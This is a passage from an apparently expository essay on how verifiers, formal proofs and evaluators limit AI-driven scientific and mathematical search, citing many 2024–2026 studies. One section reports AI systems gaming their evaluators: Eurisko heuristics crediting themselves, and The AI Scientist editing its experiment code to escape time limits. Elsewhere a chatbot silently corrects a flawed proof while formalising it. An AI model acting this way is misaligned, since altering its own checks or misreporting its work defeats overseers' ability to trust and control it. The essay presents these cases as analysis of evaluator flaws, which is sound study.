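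Some certificates are too long to check easily. In 2016 three computer scientists proved that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in two colours gives all three numbers in some Pythagorean triple (such as 3, 4 and 5) the same colour. Their proof filled 200 terabytes. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured without this happening, and a laptop can check such a colouring in moments.

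A written argument is a weaker certificate because no program checks it. In Kulkarni's Algorithmist, one of the reviewing agents also compares each proof with the code that implements it.

### Formal proofs and what they prove

In mathematics, the most reliable general certificate is a formal proof that Lean can check. Formal proofs are especially useful for AI-generated mathematics because informal AI proofs have often been wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind study in which only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős were "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon*'s agents translated all seven target theorems from two research papers into Lean, with complete proofs.

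The cost of searching for formal proofs has become modest. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each, and required a formal proof. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, so each solution cost roughly $10,000. Formal proofs can still be very long. According to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines.

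Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, includes an example of a mismatch. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and wrote that the coefficient of x^i must be odd for every i. But every polynomial has a coefficient of zero for each power above its degree, as 3x + 1 does for x², and zero is even. No polynomial could meet the definition, so a prover could have trivially proved any claim about all such polynomials. The corrected version considers only powers up to the polynomial's degree.

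The original wording of a problem can also be flawed. Erdős Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are at least a given fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. As worded, the problem has a trivial answer when that fraction is less than one, because the two products are identical if a and b both equal n. The corrected statement also limits how far a + b may exceed n. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Erdős's intended meaning was still unclear when an AI system called Aristotle produced its first proof in January 2026. Aristotle produced another formal proof two days later, which became the first recognised case of AI solving an Erdős problem autonomously.

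Formal statements often fail to match the problems they are meant to express. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 such mismatches. Nearly half misrepresented something clearly stated in the original text, and about a third came from overlooking how Lean treats numbers and other objects. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were slightly different problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended, the only kind that could give a prover undeserved credit. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found the same fault in an older benchmark, where some statements covered only non-negative numbers when the problem concerned all real numbers.

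People can find many mismatches between a formal statement and the intended problem before a search begins. Over a third of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* are small theorems that test the definitions, such as easy special cases that ought to be true. Automated provers also regularly try to prove and disprove the open conjectures, and when they succeed, it is mostly because the statement is faulty. A statement tested in this way can then be used to check any proof found later. For example, OpenAI announced a Lean proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The proof used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes.

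Having an AI model review its own translations is less reliable. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that an AI agent failed to catch in several rounds of review. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing bigger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on AI models to check the meaning. Bastounis and colleagues recount that one Lean user examined a book in which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and found none without a fatal error.

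A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a true statement with a faulty proof, which factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked it to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof. The researchers found larger differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but its nearest counterpart in Lean needs five. The theorem is still proved, because Lean checked a complete argument for it, but a mathematician who reuses the paper's version of the estimate cannot rely on that check.

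Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a particular statement. The check is usually far quicker than reading the proof, since the statement and its definitions may fill a page even when the proof runs to millions of lines.

### Simulators and learned predictors

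In experimental science, a simulator calculates the result of a test from physical laws, and a learned predictor estimates it from past measurements. Either can replace most of the slow tests. In the example with $1,000 checks, suppose that a $1 simulation accepts 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, and that a laboratory tests only the accepted candidates. The cost per success falls from $1 million to about $65,000. If the simulation instead accepts 50% of bad candidates, the cost per success is about $627,000.

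A search tends to increase a predictor's errors because it looks for unusual candidates, which are least like the data used to fit the predictor. Suppose a material's true strength is 10x − x², where x is the percentage of an additive. A team measures samples with 1%, 2% and 3% of the additive and fits a straight line, 3.3 + 6x.

| Additive | True strength | Predicted strength | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
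| 2% | 16 | 15.3 | −0.7 |
| 3% | 21 | 21.3 | +0.3 |
| 5% | 25 | 33.3 | +8.3 |
| 8% | 16 | 51.3 | +35.3 |
| 10% | 0 | 63.3 | +63.3 |

The line fits the measured samples so well that its errors could be mistaken for ordinary measurement noise. But a search from 0% to 10% would return 10%, where the material has no strength.

Even if the true relationship were a straight line, predictions would get less certain farther from the data. With a measurement error of one unit, the standard error of the fitted line is about 0.6 at 2% and 5.7 at 10%.

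A common safeguard is to fit several predictors and distrust the candidates on which they disagree. Lines through each pair of measurements predict strengths of 56, 63 and 72 at 10%. That spread is a warning, but it greatly understates the error because all three predictors rest on the same mistaken assumption. A real test at 10% would reveal the error. Teams therefore often alternate between searching with the predictor, testing some of the candidates it ranks highest, and retraining it on the results. This still requires some slow tests, but far fewer than testing every candidate.

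Physical simulators usually extrapolate better than curves fitted to data, but they rely on approximations that can fail for new kinds of material. An error is harmless if it doesn't change the ranking of candidates. For example, a simulator that underestimates every candidate's strength by half still identifies the strongest one.

### Combining weak verifiers

When no single verifier is good enough, a team can combine several and give more weight to the better ones, but it is hard to tell which are better without a large set of labelled answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that estimates which verifiers are better from how often they agree. The "gap" in the title is the difference between coverage and the success rate.

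A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three verifiers each judge right and wrong answers equally well and make independent errors. If verifier i is correct with probability α_i, let c_i = 2α_i − 1. If m_ij is twice the agreement rate of verifiers i and j, minus one, then m_ij = c_i·c_j. It follows that

c_1 = √(m_12 · m_13 / m_23).

If verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%, which can be calculated without labeling any answers. The best way to combine their votes is to weight each one by log(α/(1 − α)), where α is the verifier's accuracy, so the 90% verifier outvotes the other two together.

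Weaver combines the scores of many verifiers. It allows each verifier to have different error rates on right and wrong answers, and discards the least reliable ones. It needs labels for about 1% of the answers to estimate how often the generator is right. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and 33 judges and reward models available as verifiers, Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, scored 86.7%. Running so many verifiers takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing for verification by up to 99.97%.

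The estimates depend on the verifiers making independent errors, but real judges often share mistakes. In the simplified case, suppose the second and third verifiers are copies of the one that is right 60% of the time. They always agree, so the formula puts their accuracy at 100% and the good verifier's at only 58%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* later tested Weaver's combined score, which beat the model judges on MATH-500 but did about three to six points worse than a single judge on GPQA. A team should therefore compare the combined score with its best single verifier on labelled examples before relying on it.

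### Critics that point to one error

Experts can check candidates that no program can, but they have little time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed a filter that removes as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting hardly any correct ones. Their system, OSVerify, relies on the fact that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one, an observation Christiano also uses in his argument about pointed-out flaws.

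1. A language model splits the solution in two, then usually splits each half again.
2. It looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in every part, with the full text available each time.
3. A second step judges each proposed error 16 times as unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The system rejects the solution if, for any one error, the share of "serious" verdicts reaches a threshold. Otherwise an expert reads the solution.

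Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 judgements of each whole solution. Both methods used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, to imitate checking problems beyond a verifier's own ability. The table shows the share of wrong solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
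| Putnam competition problems | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

With OSVerify, experts would have had to read 46% fewer wrong solutions on average than with voting, or 57% fewer after further training of its second step. The advantage doesn't come only from using more computing, since at about 128,000 tokens per solution on the Putnam problems, OSVerify rejected 86% of wrong solutions, compared with 41% for voting.

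These results rest on only 35 to 50 correct solutions per test set, so a 5% limit means wrongly rejecting at most one or two. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test solutions themselves, which inflates every method's results. In a stricter check, they set the thresholds on 100 other correct Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and two of 50 correct ones, while voting could not reject any wrong solutions without exceeding the limit.

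The filter saves experts time but does not replace them. If one solution in 100 is correct, an expert must read about 100 solutions to find a correct one without a filter, about 68 after voting, and about 45 after OSVerify. These estimates use the FirstProof-Eval rates before further training. On that set, OSVerify still passes 42% of wrong solutions, which is far too many for a system that publishes whatever passes.

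With more capable models, OSVerify has found errors that other reviewers missed. It reported mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main results held after corrections. It also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Its criticisms can therefore be valuable, but these cases don't establish how many errors it misses.

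### Questioning a stronger, untrusted prover

A certificate is a single message that the verifier checks alone. Complexity theorists have shown that a verifier can check far more if it can ask random questions. In a standard illustration, a person who cannot distinguish red from green holds a ball of each colour, and a friend insists that the balls differ in colour. The person hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would answer 20 questions correctly about once in a million tries.

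In an interactive proof, an efficient verifier questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may give false answers. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that such a verifier can settle with only a tiny chance of accepting a false claim. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the two classes are equal. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, so the verifier can check claims that seem to have no short certificate, such as the claim that a 3-SAT problem has no solution.

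The main technique turns a claim about exponentially many cases into a claim about one random case. Suppose the prover says that the formula "x or y" has three satisfying settings.

1. The verifier rewrites the formula as x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the setting satisfies it and 0 otherwise.
2. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the result, x + 1.
3. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
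4. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, and asks the prover to justify the value 5 + 1 = 6. The prover sends 5 − 4y, which gives 5 + 1 = 6 for y = 0 and y = 1.
5. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and confirms directly that 5 + 7 − 35 equals 5 − 28.

A prover who claimed four settings would have to send a false expression in step 2, such as 2x + 1. This equals the correct expression, x + 1, only when x = 0, so for almost any random x the prover must then defend another false value. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the protocol takes only 100 rounds, even though there are 2^100 settings. If the verifier works modulo a prime near 10^18, it accepts a false claim with probability below one in ten trillion.

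The guarantee depends on conditions that rarely hold outside mathematics. The verifier must be able to check one final value exactly, as in step 5. No formula gives the effect of a drug on a patient, so that check would require a trial. The method also works because a prover that lies about the total must also lie almost everywhere else. In a laboratory's records, one measurement can be false without affecting any other, so random spot checks will probably miss it. The theorem also allows the prover unlimited computing power, whereas a real AI system may be unable to answer the verifier's questions even when its claim is true.

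### Where to spend the next dollar

A team with money left can spend it on more candidates, a better generator or better checking. The best choice depends on how much it has already spent. Suppose one candidate in 100 is correct, and generating a candidate and checking it with the earlier verifier, which accepts 95% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones, costs $1 in total. For $2 per candidate, the team could instead use either a generator that is right twice as often or a stricter verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 0.2% of wrong ones. The success formula gives these chances of submitting a correct candidate.

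| Total budget | More candidates | Better generator | Better checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 15% | 16% | 9% |
| $200 | 32% | 48% | 55% |
| $2,000 | 32% | 49% | 82% |

With $20, the main risk is that no correct candidate appears, so it is a mistake to halve the number of candidates to pay for better checking. With $2,000, there are many correct candidates, and the precision ceiling determines the result. If the better generator's mistakes also passed the check twice as often, its ceiling would fall from 49% to 33%, and it would lose nearly all its advantage.

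*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested such choices on mathematics, science questions, programming and software-repair agents. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, uses a labelled pilot to estimate how hard the tasks are and how often the verifier errs. It then picks the combination of generators, candidates and checks with the highest predicted success. In every setting, at least one version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the choice that turned out to be best. Each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of the best choice in at least one setting. The table shows where three of these rules did relatively well and where they did relatively badly.

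| Rule | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest model | 0.9 points (CodeContests) | 12.4 points (MATH) |
| Have one judge check each answer | 0.1 points (MATH-500) | 2.6 points (GPQA) |
| Have nine judges check each answer | 1.7 points (MATH-500) | 3.8 points (GPQA) |

The strongest model did badly on MATH because small budgets were too small for it to generate even one answer. With a budget of four units, SPLIT generated three answers with a smaller model and reached 36%. On software repairs, a fixed acceptance threshold reduced the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs when there was no second attempt. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

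SPLIT also depends on its assumptions. One version lost 2.4 points on the software repairs because it treated the verifier as equally reliable on every task. But the planner only has to rank the options roughly correctly, which it can do with inaccurate forecasts. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, yet its choices lost only about half a point because most of the error affected every option alike. A rough pilot on similar solved problems may therefore be enough to decide where to spend the money, even if it can't predict whether the search will succeed.

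## What a search with a fixed evaluator cannot find

An evaluator can be fast, easy to run and free of noise but still measure something other than what the researcher wants. The ceiling claim, that the evaluator limits what search can find, depends on this mismatch. Advice on dividing a budget between candidates and checks assumes that there is no mismatch when the evaluator works properly.

### The score and the goal

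Let E(x) be the evaluator's score for candidate x, and let G(x) be how well x serves the researcher's real goal. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithm discovery without reference to G, as finding the program that maximises E when the search can learn about E only by submitting programs.

Suppose a company wants a program that tidies up customers' addresses, and its evaluator runs 20 tests. The search produces four programs in this order.

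| Program | E: tests passed, out of 20 | G: real addresses handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 70% |
| B | 19 | 98% |
| C | 20 | 85% |
| D | 20 | 99.9% |

After three programs the search ranks C highest, although B is better. It then produces D, the best of all, but D only ties with C, so the scores give no reason to replace C. No later program can score above 20, so the scores can no longer show which changes improve the program. Even a search that examined every possible program would end with a large set that pass all 20 tests and no way to choose among them. Repeating the tests would not help, because the count is right every time and there is no random error to average out.

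The loss is small if E stays close to G. Put both on the same scale and suppose that they differ by at most ε for every candidate. Let x_E be the candidate with the best score and x_G the one that is really best. Then

G(x_E) ≥ E(x_E) − ε ≥ E(x_G) − ε ≥ G(x_G) − 2ε,

so a perfect search falls short of the best candidate by at most 2ε. The difficulty is that the condition must hold for *every* candidate. An evaluator may be accurate to within one point on all the programs that people write, and wrong by 80 points on a strange one that only a search would produce. If the goal is exactly what the evaluator measures, as in factoring, ε is zero and the ceiling costs nothing.

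### Discovering training objectives

Machine learning is a good test of the ceiling claim because researchers have run searches with an explicit E and then measured the winners in other ways. Training adjusts a network to lower the value of a loss function, a formula for how bad the network's outputs are. In objective discovery, a language model writes this formula as code, the system trains a network with it, and a benchmark scores the trained network.

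Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, ran an early search of this kind for better ways to train chatbots on people's preferences. Each training example has a prompt, an answer that a rater preferred and an answer that the rater rejected. Let ρ measure how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, compared with the model it started from. A standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the loss

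log(1 + e^(−βρ)),

which falls as ρ rises. The constant β sets how quickly it falls. The search for alternatives ran as follows.

1. GPT-4 received the code and scores of several known losses and wrote a new one.
2. Automatic tests checked that the code worked. If it failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
3. The system trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the new loss, which took about 30 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors.
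4. The trained model answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10.
5. GPT-4 received the grade and proposed the next loss.

Each evaluation therefore took about four GPU-hours plus the grading, and the search tried about 100 losses. The table lists DPO and the seven best new losses. The last column gives results from AlpacaEval, a later test in which a judge compared each model's answers with GPT-4's.

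| Loss | E: MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval: answers preferred to GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.1% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.6% |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.3% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.2% |

All seven new losses beat DPO on MT-Bench, but only three beat it on AlpacaEval, and the winner of the search, DBAQL, was not one of them. The rank correlation between the seven losses' scores on the two benchmarks is only 0.32. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP as their main result because it did well across several later tests, although it came sixth of the seven in the search.

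MT-Bench had also almost stopped distinguishing between good losses. The seven scores span 0.078 points, which is also the difference between two models trained with the same DPO loss, one by Lu and colleagues and one that its developers had already released. A search that kept increasing this score would largely have been selecting for random variation.

Training with DiscoPOP also fails at some values of β, which the search could not have penalised because all its training runs used β = 0.05. DiscoPOP's loss blends DPO's formula with a second one, e^(−βρ), and the blend has a local minimum where the model slightly favours the rejected answer. When Lu and colleagues later trained a model to write positive film reviews with β = 0.01, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones, probably because it had settled in that minimum. With β at 2.5 or more, training collapsed.

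*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) used the same approach for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. E was the average of two scores, one for forgetting the chosen data and one for keeping other abilities. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote ten losses, then five variations on each of the best five, then ten variations on each of the best three of those 25, for a total of 65. A full search took 10 to 20 hours on two A100s. That is about 20 to 40 minutes of GPU time per loss, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure, partly because the system trained only small add-ons to each network.

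EvoMU's gains were larger than DiscoPOP's. On TOFU-5%, where a model must forget 5% of a set of invented authors, its loss scored 0.65 for retained abilities, against 0.58 for the best earlier method. On WMDP, which tests the removal of hazardous knowledge, it matched the strongest earlier method on forgetting and raised accuracy on general questions from 44% to 53%.

Yet the forgetting score does not quite measure the goal, which is a model that behaves as if it had never encountered the data. On TOFU-5%, a model trained without the chosen authors scored 0.61 on a measure of how much its answers differed in wording from the originals, because any two sensible answers to a question share some words. EvoMU's model scored 1.00, so its answers shared almost no wording with the originals. A loss that exactly reproduced the model trained without those authors would have scored lower on both halves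 of E, and the search would have discarded it.

Batorski and Swoboda also tried the TOFU-5% loss on other benchmarks without changing it. It worked well on TOFU-10% and WMDP but badly on MUSE, which involves forgetting long passages. After unlearning the Harry Potter books, the model still scored 40 on a measure of word-for-word recall, compared with zero for a loss found for that task. They conclude that each kind of data needs its own search, and warn that optimising for a benchmark can create misleading confidence.

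### A search for measures of uncertainty

How far a discovery extends beyond E can depend on how the new task differs from the original. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that estimate a language model's uncertainty, so that users know which of its statements to distrust. Each program turns statistics about the model's output, such as the probability of each word, into a single number. Most searches ran for 500 rounds and produced two programs per round.

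E measured how well these numbers separated true from false claims in PopQA, a set of factual questions. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen true one. The team tested the best programs on nine datasets, eight of which the search had never used. ROC-AUC rose by up to 6.7% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 0.75 to 0.80. The best programs significantly beat the strongest hand-designed method on six datasets and tied with it on one.

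The same programs did poorly at selective prediction, in which a system withholds its most uncertain answers. The answers included summaries and translations, which vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is ideal, the hand-designed method averaged 54.4, a leading program written by a Claude model averaged 54.3, and one written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B averaged 52.5.

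Seleznyov and colleagues suggest that rewarding the search for telling true from false did not favor programs that made finer distinctions of quality. They also note that the new answers were longer, but length is a weaker explanation, because several of the Claude programs were slightly ahead on the dataset with the longest answers. When the team ran the search again with selective prediction as E, the new programs matched or slightly beat the existing methods. The generator could therefore already write suitable programs, but the first evaluator had not selected them.

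### When a search exploits its evaluator

All these searches ranked serious attempts in the wrong order, but a search can also find candidates that score well only because of a flaw in the evaluator. An early example is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It searched for heuristics, or rules of thumb for making discoveries, and rated each one by its results. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) recounts that some heuristics took over the rating process and gave themselves credit.

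*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a related case. The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, could edit the code of its own experiments, and it did so to get around their time limits. Its developers found such attempts easy to spot and fix but warned that a more devious agent could be harder to oversee. Both cases suggest keeping the scoring code and the limits out of the search's reach, though this does not help if the flaw is in what the evaluator measures.

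### Concepts that are worth more on other tasks

Cao and Yang argue that a fixed evaluator is most limiting when the discovery is a new concept. A clinical trial is slow, but everyone knows in advance what it should measure. The tasks that would prove a new concept's value may not exist yet, and people may need the concept to describe them. Entropy was justified by the new theories and technologies it made possible, not by improving a score that physicists already used. Cao and Yang call this difficulty the "verifier gap", which is narrower than the generator–verifier gap.

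One proposal is that a useful concept should shorten the solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of its own definition, and should bring some previously unsolvable tasks within the search budget. Suppose a concept takes 20 lines of code to define and shortens every program that uses it from 50 lines to 30. Counting the definition, the total for a single task is 50 lines with or without the concept. For ten tasks, it falls from 500 lines to 320. An evaluator that covers only the first task would therefore measure no benefit from the concept.

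The formal version of these conditions needs repair because it counts an unsolvable task as having a solution of infinite length. If any task was unsolvable before the concept was added, the total solution length was infinite, so every concept that makes all the tasks solvable passes the length condition, however clumsy it is. The condition makes more sense if it covers only tasks that are solvable both with and without the concept.

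Leleu and colleagues' system illustrates how a search with a fixed evaluator can weight concepts. A language model lists the concepts in each program, and the system favours those that are more common in high-scoring programs than in low-scoring ones. In a simplified version, a concept that appears in 30% of the high-scoring programs and 10% of the low-scoring ones gets a weight of 3. A concept useful only for other tasks gets a weight of about 1, the same as an irrelevant one.

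The problem remains even when a search is guaranteed to find every valid result eventually. Avestimehr and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a loop that accepts no wrong candidates, never loses a discovery and always keeps some chance of producing each valid result. The last condition restricts the generator. The theorem also assumes a finite list of valid results, fixed from the start, which excludes any concept that changes what people count as a valid result.

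Cao and Yang's historical examples are persuasive but selective. People forget the many concepts that were kept for decades but, unlike entropy, never proved useful. The examples therefore do not show how often a search should keep an idea that scores badly.

A search with a fixed evaluator can also produce valuable concepts by accident. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture depends on a new error-correcting code. The proof checker did not score the code's other possible uses, but mathematicians can now look for them. This counts against the strongest version of the ceiling claim, that a search produces nothing of value beyond E, but is consistent with the weaker version, that a search produces such things only when they also happen to raise E.

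Rewarding a more general quality can make a search less dependent on a particular task. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) guides an open-ended search by Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a result changes earlier beliefs. This can reward findings that nobody set as a target. But surprise is also a fixed criterion, and an imperfect one, since a surprising result can be trivial and an important experiment may confirm what everyone expected. Cao and Yang raise a similar objection to systems that reward curiosity, because these systems measure progress with the concepts they already have.

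### A proposed limit on learned evaluators

In *The Novelty Ceiling*, presented at ICML 2026, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues try to calculate the ceiling for an AI scientist that proposes hypotheses and judges them with an evaluator learned from existing data. They prove that beyond a certain distance from that data, the evaluator gives no reliable signal. Without human help, the system settles into proposing hypotheses within that distance at a rate of O(1/T), where T is the running time, so running it ten times as long leaves roughly a tenth as much outside.

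In their analysis, the distance depends on the corpus diameter and the VC-dimension. The corpus diameter is how far apart the two most different items in the training data are. The VC-dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of items that the rules can label yes or no in every possible combination. For example, rules of the form "accept anything above a threshold" have a VC-dimension of 1, because they can label a single number either way but cannot accept the smaller of two numbers and reject the larger.

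Karuturi and colleagues also derive the smallest share of hypotheses that a system must send to a human expert to keep making discoveries at a given rate. Adding unusual examples to the training data lowers this share exponentially. They prove that, for a fixed amount of expert time, sending the most novel hypotheses is better than sending random ones or those about which the evaluator is least certain. This is plausible because a learned evaluator can be confidently wrong on hypotheses far from its training data, as the straight-line predictor of a material's strength was.

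The ceiling's scope depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the evaluator learns only from the original data. The theorem does not cover a loop that runs real experiments or uses a proof checker, because such a loop receives new information about distant candidates.

Even without a guarantee, a learned evaluator can make correct predictions away from its data. The straight line failed at 10% additive, where the material has no strength, but a parabola through the same three measurements correctly predicts zero there. The parabola extrapolates better because it has the right form. The spread of the data is the same for both, and the parabola is the more flexible rule, so neither spread nor flexibility explains the difference. Any bound on how far a learned evaluator can extrapolate must therefore assume something about how the truth behaves away from the data, and a system with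 better scientific knowledge might do better than the bound suggests.

Karuturi and colleagues say that the ceiling does not depend on the model's scale, but scale can still affect it indirectly because a neural network's VC-dimension generally increases with its number of parameters. The definition of distance also matters, because two hypotheses can look almost identical when only one is true. Karuturi and colleagues' remedy also requires experts who can judge unfamiliar hypotheses correctly, and the researchers in *TASTE* often could not agree with one another.

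The measured ceilings were within 8% of the calculated ones in two sets of experiments, one on rediscovering physics formulas and the other on predicting which drugs act on which proteins. These results are good support for the bound when researchers already have answers to compare with, but weaker evidence about hypotheses with no known answer.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) shows how much such limits depend on their assumptions. It starts from a 2024 theory by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about why language models produce falsehoods. Under that theory's assumptions, it is essentially impossible for any learning algorithm to discover a true statement that was absent from its training data. The paper instead assumes that a small frontier of conjectures lies between the known facts and a vast number of falsehoods. If a share γ of the model's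 frontier statements is true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood, or one discovery for every four falsehoods when γ is 20%. Discovery is then possible, but a verifier is still needed to tell the true conjectures from the false ones.

### Changing the evaluator

The simplest objection to the ceiling claim is that people can change the evaluator. In the address example, an employee might notice that program C fails on real addresses and turn some of the failures into five new tests. C would then lose to D. This can take little work, because people need to inspect only the winning candidates, not the thousands that lost. The new tests raise the ceiling, but only because someone compared C with the real goal. The search is still limited by which failures people notice, however often they revise the tests.

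Held-out tests, which the search never uses, can reveal such failures automatically, as AlpacaEval did for DBAQL. But AlpacaEval and MT-Bench both used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. If that judge favours a certain style of answer, a loss that encourages the style will score higher on both. A held-out test can therefore expose a candidate that overfits the questions used in the search, but not an error that both tests share.

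A test also stops being held out once a team uses it to choose among candidates. The AlpacaEval results have standard errors of about one percentage point. If all seven new losses were equally good, the best result would, by luck, be about 1.4 points above their true value on average. DiscoPOP beat DPO by 2.0 points, and PADLL, the highest of the seven, beat DPO by 2.8. Some of each lead may therefore come from selection, and only a fresh test after the choice could measure how much.

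The most ambitious response to the limits of a fixed evaluator is to search for better evaluators too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that improves AI agents and their evaluators together.

1. The system freezes one evaluator for a period and uses its verdicts to choose among agents.
2. Meanwhile, it creates modified evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with trusted labels, such as human grades for proofs.
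3. At the end of the period, a new evaluator takes over only if it has the best record on those examples.
4. The system then deletes the records that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes verdicts from two standards.

To avoid rewarding luck, the system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, which the true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets an estimate of 53%, and one that is right on 75 of 100 gets 67%, so the system prefers the second.

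Iacob and colleagues prove that if each accuracy estimate is within η of the evaluator's true score on the labelled examples, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than its predecessor. The reasoning is the same as for E and G, with the labelled examples in place of the goal. The system can change its evaluator many times, but the examples used to compare evaluators stay fixed. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such a benchmark may limit how good the evaluators can become.

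The clearest gain was in software engineering. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system's best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. The evolving evaluator reviewed each agent's code and gave the search extra guidance, but ordinary software tests still determined the final score, so the better evaluator helped the search get closer to an existing standard.

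It is harder to tell whether the system improved work that lacks such tests. For scientific papers, the average acceptance rate from four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. However, one of the four came from the system itself, the strictest accepted only 5%, and no human reviewed the papers. For competition proofs, the best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built rival, but fewer of its proofs earned full marks (48% compared with 55%). These differences are within the margin of error, and the agent's lead in average grade disappeared without the system's own grader.

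The fixed-evaluator search, which rewarded agreement with past decisions, produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore changed the search so that, after each replacement, candidate reviewers also earned credit for rejecting the AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer no longer favoured AI-written papers, accepting 29–31% of them and 32% of the papers in the labelled set. Its accuracy on the labelled papers was 80%, lower than the more lenient reviewer's.

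Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody had established that they were. If the AI-written papers were worse, the new reviewer was still too lenient towards them. If some of the AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted were good, the new rule rewarded rejecting good work. The researchers adopted the rule because they judged the old reviewer to be biased. Nothing inside the search could test that judgement, so someone would have to read the papers to check it.

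## How well the argument fits what AI has discovered

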